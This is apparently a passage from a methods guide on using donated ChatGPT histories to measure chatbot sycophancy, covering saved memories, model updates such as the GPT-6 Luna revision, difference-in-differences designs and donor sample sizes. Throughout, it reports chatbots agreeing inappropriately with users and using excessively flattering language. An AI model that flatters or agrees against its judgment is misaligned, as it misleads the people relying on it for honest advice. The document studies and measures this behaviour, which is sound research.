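The message's phrasing affected agreement more than the profile did. With no context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that showed a lot. A donor who becomes more insistent could therefore raise agreement by more than her stored profile does.

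The profile's effect shrank when a conversation of 32,000 tokens separated it from the message. If a chatbot places the profile at the start of each conversation, agreement caused by memory should be strongest in opening messages and weaker late in very long chats. Most chats are far too short to show this decline. The people and profiles were synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of the effect on ordinary users.

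### What an export shows about memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* provides a way to date saved memories. The researchers searched the exports of 80 ChatGPT users for messages from the bio tool containing the phrase "model set context updated". Each of these messages links to the one before it, so the researchers could trace the saved note and the user message that prompted it.

They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 donors, about 32 each. Only 84 followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "store", so the system apparently wrote the other 96% without being asked. The keyword search would miss requests phrased in other ways, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that most entries were unrequested. By contrast, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to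 remember.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. A note like this seems more likely than one about a favourite food to soften a reply about a risky plan. The paper also classified 84% of entries as directly grounded in what the user had written, so the other 16% may misrepresent them.

For each dated entry, the analyst can record its topic, whether it states an opinion or plan, and whether it omits an objection the chatbot raised. MIST suggests that entries with a missing objection need the closest attention.

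The bio tool's messages show when the system wrote a note, but not when it used one. They also don't show which past chats the system retrieved for a reply, or how it worded them for the model. In the app, a Sources button may appear below a reply. OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor behind the reply, and that the memory summary may omit details. A donor who wants a record should save the sources while she is using the app.

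Since June 2026, OpenAI has been moving users from a list of separate memory notes to a summary that ChatGPT updates continually. Changes to this summary may be harder to trace because an export may lack a dated message for each one.

### Comparing replies with and without memory

| Design | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same messages in regular chats, memory on and off | Effect of the current memory | Test chats can enter the memory |
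| Same messages in personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats | Effect of memory, instructions and plugins together | Says little about memory as it was months ago |
| Deleting a memory | Effect of that memory | Copies may survive elsewhere |
| Dated entries in one history | Change in replies after each entry | The donor's situation changed too |
| Release dates that differ by plan or region | Effect of a new memory feature | Needs several donors |

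Temporary chats give the cleanest comparison for a donor who still has her account. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* introduced them as chats that don't use memory, but since August 2026 users have been able to choose a personalised or unpersonalised version before the chat starts. Neither version adds to memory, so one test can't influence the next, whereas regular test chats become part of the history that later replies can draw on.

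The donor sends each old opening message several times in both versions, in random order, with the same model selected. To measure the effect of memory alone, she should first clear her custom instructions and disconnect plugins. She should also turn off Fast answers, a feature that answers common factual questions without using memory. She has to copy the replies before closing each temporary chat, because these chats don't appear in her history, and saving one turns it into a regular chat that memory can use.

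Sending 100 messages five times in each version requires 1,000 chats, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. The standard error of the difference would be at most 3.2 points, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect.

A donor could also toss a coin before each of her real conversations from now on to decide whether to personalise it. Her topics and moods would then be similar on average in both groups of conversations. However, she would know which version she was using, and might explain more about herself when the chatbot had no notes about her.

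According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, from which ChatGPT may still draw the same fact. When a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. If she turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. An unchanged agreement rate the day after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that memory had no effect. The donor should export her history before deleting anything.

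A researcher can use dated memory entries to compare replies before and after an entry was saved, without running new chats. However, the system saves an entry because of something the user has just said. If an entry about a user's plan to open a bakery appears in the week she gives notice at work, later replies may be more supportive because she has already decided, rather than because of the entry. Comparing replies to her bakery messages with replies to her other messages, before and after that date, accounts for changes that affected both, but not for changes in the bakery plan itself.

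### Release dates that differed between users

OpenAI lists these changes to personalisation in its 2026 release notes:

| Date | Change | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | OpenAI withdrew the "Nerdy" style and moved its users to the default personality | Users who had chosen it |
| 22 April | Fast answers, which skip memory and past chats | All plans |
| 5 May | Better use of past chats, saved memories, files and Gmail | Plus and Pro |
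| 4 June | Automatically updated memory | Plus and Pro in the US first, then other plans and countries over several weeks |
| 15 July | Limit on custom instructions raised from 1,500 to 5,000 characters | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education |
| 27 August | Choice of personalised temporary chats | Gradual release, no plans named |

An analyst could easily confuse the effects of memory and a model update in May, when OpenAI released a memory upgrade for subscribers and began replacing GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant for everyone on the same day. The analyst couldn't separate the two effects using only a Plus subscriber's history. Free users got the new model without the memory upgrade, so comparing how replies changed for free users and subscribers could isolate the upgrade's effect, if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Subscribers could stay on GPT-5.3 Instant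 for three months, so the comparison should include only those post-release replies labelled GPT-5.5 Instant.

A better comparison is between subscribers in the US and subscribers elsewhere during June. OpenAI changed the model menu on 10 June and retired GPT-5.2 on 12 June, but both changes applied in every country, so their effects should roughly cancel out. The new memory was still rolling out on 12 June. Users received a notice when it reached them and could switch back to the old system, so donors should report the date of the notice and the date of any switch back. The next section covers how to estimate effects from staggered releases like this one.

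Earlier memory releases also differed by plan. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that Plus and Pro subscribers got better recall of past chats in January 2026. According to BGR, free users got only a "lightweight" version when they first gained access to past chats. Two donors with memory turned on may therefore have had different versions of it on the same date.

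### The invented donor's ninth month

The donor turned memory on at the start of month nine, two months after Model B arrived. The obvious comparison is between months seven and eight (100 scored opportunities) and months nine to twelve (200), all of which used Model B.

Suppose that memory has no effect on the first day and that its effect then grows steadily, reaching 12 points at the end of month twelve. The average over those four months is only 6 points. With independent replies and agreement near 50%, the standard error of the comparison is

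√(0.25 / 100 + 0.25 / 200) = 0.061, or about 6 points.

She would have about a 17% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing only month eight with month nine would be worse, because memory adds an average of 1.5 points in its first month and the standard error is 10. Using month twelve alone as the "after" period would capture 10.5 points of the effect, but the chance of detecting it would be only about 23%, and she would have had longer to change in other ways.

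More messages would not solve the second problem. If her own phrasing had been raising agreement by 2 points a month since month seven, the two periods would differ by 6 points even if memory had no effect, because their midpoints are three months apart. A change in slope at month nine would be better evidence of a memory effect. But in this example memory adds only 3 points a month, and the slope over months nine to twelve has a standard error of about 3 points a month, so the change would be hard to distinguish from noise.

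The effect might also appear immediately. If she let ChatGPT use past chats as well as saved memories, it could draw on eight months of conversations from the first day, whereas with only saved memories turned on, the store could have started almost empty. Her entry in the model log should therefore record which settings she changed, not just "memory turned on".

A better approach is to use the dated entries to rebuild her memory as it stood at the end of each month from nine to twelve. The analyst then replays the same 100 opening messages on Model B with each version of her memory, with no memory, and with an invented person's memory of similar length. If agreement rises month by month with her memory but not with the invented person's, the likely cause is what the system stored about her. This test leaves out any past chats that the real system retrieved, and the provider may present the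 memory to the model in a different form. Comparing personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats would include both the retrieved chats and the provider's format, but only for her memory on the day of the test.

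## Pooling histories from many donors

With 75 scored opportunities on each side of an update, an analysis of the invented donor's history can reliably detect only a jump of about 23 points or more. Fifty donors with as many opportunities each would provide 3,750 on each side. Pooling would also allow comparisons that are impossible with her history alone, because some donors would have used the chatbot for much longer than she had when the update arrived, and others would never have received it.

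### Comparing donors who did and did not get an update

A jump on the day of the invented donor's update could in principle come from something that happens at six months of use. If donors with two, fourteen and thirty months of use all show a jump on the same day, length of use is a very unlikely explanation.

Comparing donors on different plans helps rule out other causes of a change that coincides with a model update. A news story about flattery might lead donors on every plan to ask for criticism in the same week, but only some of them would also have a new model.

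A regression can combine the histories:

agreement = donor constant + date effect + tenure effect + J × updated + error

"Updated" is 1 for replies from the updated model and 0 for others. J is the average jump. The steady slopes of date and tenure remain undetermined, but this doesn't affect J.

If every donor got the update on the same day, the date alone determines "updated". With a separate effect for each week, the software then can't estimate J, and the analyst has to assume that agreement would otherwise have changed smoothly, as with a single donor. If some donors did not get the update, their replies show how agreement changed over the same weeks without it. The estimate is then a difference-in-differences:

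effect = (change among donors who got the update) − (change among donors who did not)

This comparison requires parallel trends, meaning that without the update, agreement would have changed by the same number of points in both groups. The groups can start at different levels, but a large gap makes the assumption harder to defend. For example, if a news story cuts everyone's agreement by a tenth, a group at 60% falls by 6 points and a group at 40% falls by 4, so the estimated effect is 2 points even if the update had no effect. The comparison group must also not receive the update, and neither group should change its behaviour in anticipation of it.

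The analyst must choose whether to weight messages or donors equally. In InVivoGPT, donors average 461 conversations with a standard deviation of 531, so a regression on individual messages mostly describes the heaviest users. To describe the typical donor, the analyst can calculate each donor's jump and average the results.

### When donors get the update at different times

Providers often release an update over days or weeks, and donors who are still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. But a standard regression can give a badly wrong answer if the update's effect grows over time. Suppose that an update adds 5 points in a group's first month and 15 in its second, and that nothing else changes:

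| | Month one | Month two | Month three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, updated from month two | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Late group, updated from month three | 40% | 40% | 45% |

Between months one and two, the early group rises by 5 points and the late group doesn't change, which gives the correct effect of 5. Between months two and three, the late group gets the update and rises by 5, but the early group rises by 10 because its effect is still growing. Using the early group as the comparison gives 5 − 10 = −5. A regression with a constant for each group and month averages these two results, which gives an estimate of zero.

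Borusyak and colleagues avoid this by fitting the donor and date constants only to replies from before each donor's update. They use these constants to predict what the later replies would have been without the update, then average the differences between the actual and predicted values. In the example, this gives 5 points for month two and no estimate for month three, because nobody is left on the old version by then.

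The order of release matters too. If a provider releases an update first to subscribers in one country, the differences between donors who get it early and those who get it late may change over the same weeks.

### The rise in human-like replies in InVivoGPT

InVivoGPT is large enough for many of these comparisons, with 825,672 turns from 300 donors who had been active for 714 days on average. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features rose from about 30% to 60% while users' rate stayed flat, and Karnam and colleagues attribute the increase to the model. At least four other explanations need to be ruled out before accepting that conclusion.

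A change in topics is unlikely to explain the rise. Even if a third of all turns had moved to new topics, the chatbot's rate in those topics would have had to be 90 points higher to account for the whole rise.

Voice conversations are more personal. Users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of audio turns and 13.7% of other turns. The overall figure was 14.2%, which implies that only 2% to 3% of turns used audio. If all the audio turns fell in the last third of the data, they would be about 7% of the turns there. Even if every audio turn got a human-like reply, compared with 30% of other turns, voice would raise the share of human-like replies in that third by only about 5 points.

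Memory is harder to exclude, because the researchers did not test it and OpenAI changed how ChatGPT saved memories while the rate was rising. A stored note about a bereavement could well prompt more sympathy. But 66.8% of the human-like messages contained claims of personhood, such as first-person pronouns, and it is less obvious why a stored note would make a chatbot write "I". About half the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain, so if a memory feature reached the Americans first, an analyst could test the effect of memory by comparing the two groups before the Europeans received it.

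The scoring is the weakest part of the evidence. The judge labelled these messages with 83% accuracy. Human labellers agreed almost perfectly, so ambiguous messages don't explain most of the judge's mistakes. If the true rate stayed at 30%, but the judge made no errors on early messages and mislabelled 43% of the plain ones later on, the measured rate would double to 60%. The judge's accuracy would then be 70% on later messages and 85% in a sample split evenly between early and later ones, close to the published 83%.

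Errors that lopsided are unlikely for something as easy to spot as a first-person pronoun. Counting "I" and "me" in each month's replies would be a simple check that doesn't depend on the judge.

A change by the provider is therefore the most likely cause of most of the rise. The data don't show that the model itself changed, since a new system prompt could have had the same effect. The monthly figures average over whichever donors were active, so adding a constant for each donor would show whether the rate rose for the same people. Jumps on the dates of known GPT-4o updates would strengthen the case for a provider change.

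### What the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o comparison can show

Karnam and colleagues also compared what people discussed under each model label. Besides the changes in health and programming mentioned earlier, they found that the share of conversations involving roleplay was 186% larger under GPT-4o than under GPT-3.5, and the share about mental health was 19% larger.

These figures describe what donors did while each model was the usual default. They can't show how much the model influenced donors' behavior, because most GPT-4o conversations took place later, when donors had more experience and ChatGPT had more features. Some donors may have started only after GPT-3.5 was no longer available. A better comparison would use weeks in which both model labels appear, ideally within the same donor's history, though a donor who can choose between models may pick one to suit the topic.

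The study's figures on suggestions have a similar problem. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions or requests for information rose from about 11% to almost 50% after GPT-4o's release. ChatGPT may have made more suggestions, or users may have accepted a larger share of them. Over the whole dataset, ChatGPT made suggestions in 42.9% of turns, and users followed 43% of those. Reporting both rates for each month would distinguish these explanations.

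Longer conversations also raise the share of conversations in which the user follows a suggestion at least once. If the user follows a suggestion in 5% of turns, independently each time, the chance of this happening is 14% in a conversation with 3 turns and 46% in one with 12. Measuring the rate per turn avoids this problem.

### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026

InVivoGPT ends in January 2026, so it misses a later update that suits a comparison between plans unusually well. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, to give shorter, less flattering replies. Infobae (2026) reports that the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. Both versions of Luna have the same name, so the analyst has to separate them by date.

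OpenAI described its aim as reducing "excessively flattering" language, according to a French translation in Tom's Guide. A chatbot can do this without agreeing less, for example if it stops calling a question excellent but still endorses the plan that follows. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the average reply shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and shorter replies leave less room for reservations. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. According to Infobae, OpenAI published no comparative results on flattery, so donated histories could provide information that the company has not.

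The following rates are invented, and the second period ends before ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes began to merge on 24 November:

| Invented agreement rates | 8–28 October | 29 October–18 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go donors | 48% | 40% | −8 points |
| Plus and Pro donors | 45% | 43% | −2 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −6 points |

If the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the update lowered agreement by 6 points over the first three weeks. This is a total effect, so it includes users' reactions to the update.

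The judge model's errors alone could also produce this result. If the update removed the praise from Luna's replies, a judge with the error rates in the earlier worked example would record a 6-point fall even if real agreement stayed the same. The comparison group can't correct for this, because the style of its replies didn't change. The analyst needs human labels for replies from both versions of Luna.

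Plus and Pro subscribers who reach their message limit for GPT-6 also get the updated Luna, so the update affected part of the comparison group. Suppose the fallback model writes 10% of paid users' replies in both periods, and the update also lowers agreement in those replies by 6 points. Paid users' average agreement then falls by 2.6 points instead of 2, and the estimated effect shrinks from 6 points to 5.4. Dividing 5.4 by 0.9, the difference between the groups' exposure to the update, gives 6 points again.

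The analyst could instead leave fallback replies out of both periods, provided that subscribers reached their limits about as often in each. The analyst could then use the omitted replies to check whether the update caused the fall in agreement. If it did, agreement should also drop in subscribers' fallback replies but not in replies from their main model.

Both approaches require the export to show which model wrote each reply. In August 2026, users in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, claimed that a smaller model had answered them while the app still displayed "5.6 Sol used". These claims are unverified, but it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with subscribers who send few messages and so rarely reach the limit.

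People choose whether to pay for ChatGPT, and those who pay may use it more for work. Constant differences like this cancel out, but differences in how the groups change over time do not. If more of the free users are students, November exams could change the free group's messages but not the subscribers'. Some people may also subscribe because they dislike the new replies, so the analyst should keep each donor in the group that matches their plan on 28 October, even if they switched later.

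OpenAI began moving Free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, which leaves at most 21 days of data before the update. The rollout was gradual, so some accounts had fewer. Luna also arrived with interactive elements such as calculators and diagrams, and people may have spent part of this period trying them out.

Three weeks are too few to check for parallel trends. With 100 donors in each group and 12 scored opportunities per donor each week, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups' trends is about 2.8 points per week. The midpoints of the two periods are three weeks apart, so a difference that the check could easily miss might bias the estimate by more than 8 points, which is larger than the effect in the table.

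Starting earlier would bring in other models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that on 6 August, Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default and subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Messages from the two months after that date can still show whether the two groups' topics and phrasing changed in parallel. If they did, that would be some reassurance about the users, but not about the replies of a different model.

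On 29 October, OpenAI also doubled the Work and Codex allowances on two of its Pro plans. Those subscribers may have moved some of their planning from Chat to Work, which would change the messages left in Chat. Repeating the comparison with only Plus subscribers would avoid this problem.

News could have affected both groups. On 14 October, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that the company hid features that made ChatGPT sycophantic. If the lawsuit increased requests for criticism equally among free and paying users, the effects cancel. Coverage of the Luna update is a greater concern, because it reported that the free version had changed, and some free users may have tested it.

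The analyst should also exclude voice conversations because a separate model, GPT-Live, handles almost all of them. In November, OpenAI's *Poznámky k vydaniu*, a Slovak version of its release notes, reported that voice use had almost doubled since July.

### How many donors are enough

An update may raise agreement by 15 points for one donor and lower it by 5 for another. Suppose that donors' true jumps have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each donor's measured jump also has a sampling error of about 8.1 points with 75 opportunities on each side, as calculated earlier. For 80% power at the 5% significance level:

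donors needed = 2.8² × (variance of true jumps + sampling variance) ÷ (average jump)²

For an average jump of 5 points, this gives 7.84 × (100 + 65) ÷ 25, or about 52 donors. If every donor had the same true jump, 21 would be enough.

A difference-in-differences needs about four times as many people in total because it has two groups, and the errors in both groups' changes add up. The figures in the table are for groups of equal size whose changes vary equally from person to person.

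| Scored opportunities on each side, per donor | Donors for a before-and-after comparison | Total donors for a difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 75 | 300 |
| 75 | 52 | 210 |
| 150 | 42 | 170 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 125 |

Lengthening each donor's history helps less and less, because it can't reduce the variation between people. If researchers have to choose between recruiting more donors and collecting more messages from each, recruiting more donors is usually better.

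In three weeks, someone like the invented donor would have about 35 scored opportunities, so the first row applies to the Luna update. A sample with InVivoGPT's split of 209 free users and 91 subscribers could detect effects no smaller than about 5.4 points, compared with 5 points for 300 evenly split donors.

If replies in the same conversation are as similar as in the earlier example, the study needs 60 donors instead of 52. The analyst should also calculate confidence intervals by resampling donors instead of replies, because treating the 7,800 replies from 52 donors as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points when the correct one is 1.8.

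### Why many donors still make one event

All these calculations assume that nothing else changed agreement on the day of the update. If a news story also changed it, the story could have affected every donor, and recruiting more donors would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

Suppose that, around any given date, shared events like this shift everyone's agreement by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the average jump is then

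√(165 ÷ number of donors + 3²)

This is 3.5 points with 52 donors and 3.0 with 5,000. Even with unlimited donors, a before-and-after comparison could reliably detect only jumps of about 8.4 points or more.

A comparison group removes shocks that affect both groups equally, but not those that affect only one, such as an exam season among students on the free plan. Pooling histories makes it easier to see how large such shocks are. With dozens of donors, the jumps at placebo dates contain much less sampling error, so most of what remains reflects shared events.

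Studying more updates is the best remedy. Four updates with 52 donors each would be enough to detect an average jump of 5 points in this example. Updates in which the groups swap roles are especially useful. For instance, OpenAI left Free and Go users out of its July 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol, so those users could serve as the comparison group. But effects may differ between updates, so an average describes updates in general and can't replace a good estimate for Luna.

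### Missing donors, chats and months

A comparison of donated chats can be accurate for the donors but wrong for other users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, of whom only 237 (21%) donated chats. Donors tended to have started using the chatbot earlier and to disclose more about themselves than non-donors.

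If the model agreed with donors more than with other users by the same amount all year, the difference would cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but a difference in how the update affects donors would not. Suppose an update raises agreement by 10 points for people who disclose a lot and by 2 for everyone else. If the first group makes up half of all users but 70% of donors, the average jump is 7.6 points among donors and 6 among all users.

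Weighting can correct this if researchers also survey people who don't donate, as Zhang and colleagues did. Giving each high-disclosure donor a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.7 and each other donor a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.3 brings the estimate back to 6. But weighting adjusts only for what the survey measured, so it can't account for people who refused because of one particular conversation.

Those who do donate may have deleted some chats first. If a donor's history has 40 agreements and 60 other replies in each period, and she deletes a tenth of the other replies from the second period, her agreement rate appears to rise from 40% to 42.6%. Deletion can bias a comparison between plans if the update changes which chats people want to keep. Donors have also had more time to delete older chats. Asking donors to export their history every month would reveal deletions, because a deleted chat would be in one file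 and missing from the next.

Recent changes to ChatGPT may also leave gaps in donated histories. Since October 2026, users have been able to lock chats, which hides them from the regular history, and to switch between two accounts in the mobile apps. Researchers should check whether an export includes locked chats and ask donors whether they have a second account with its own history.

People who stop using the chatbot are missing in a different way. Suppose an update raises agreement by 4 points for 80 donors, who stay, and by 15 points for another 20, who find it irritating and leave at once. The true average increase is 6.2 points, but the estimate is 4 because the 20 who left have no later replies to score. Researchers can compare how many people in each group stopped using the chatbot after the update. If the numbers differ, the average jump describes only those who stayed.

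Recruitment can hide this loss completely. InVivoGPT accepted only self-reported ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2024 because GPT-4o seemed too friendly would probably not have qualified in 2025.

Studies of long-term use have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensively, and suggest that continued use may deepen engagement. But they surveyed active users, and people with little interest may have left. Long-term users would then appear more engaged even if nobody's engagement had grown. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people when they sign up and asking them in advance to donate their chat histories even if they later quit.
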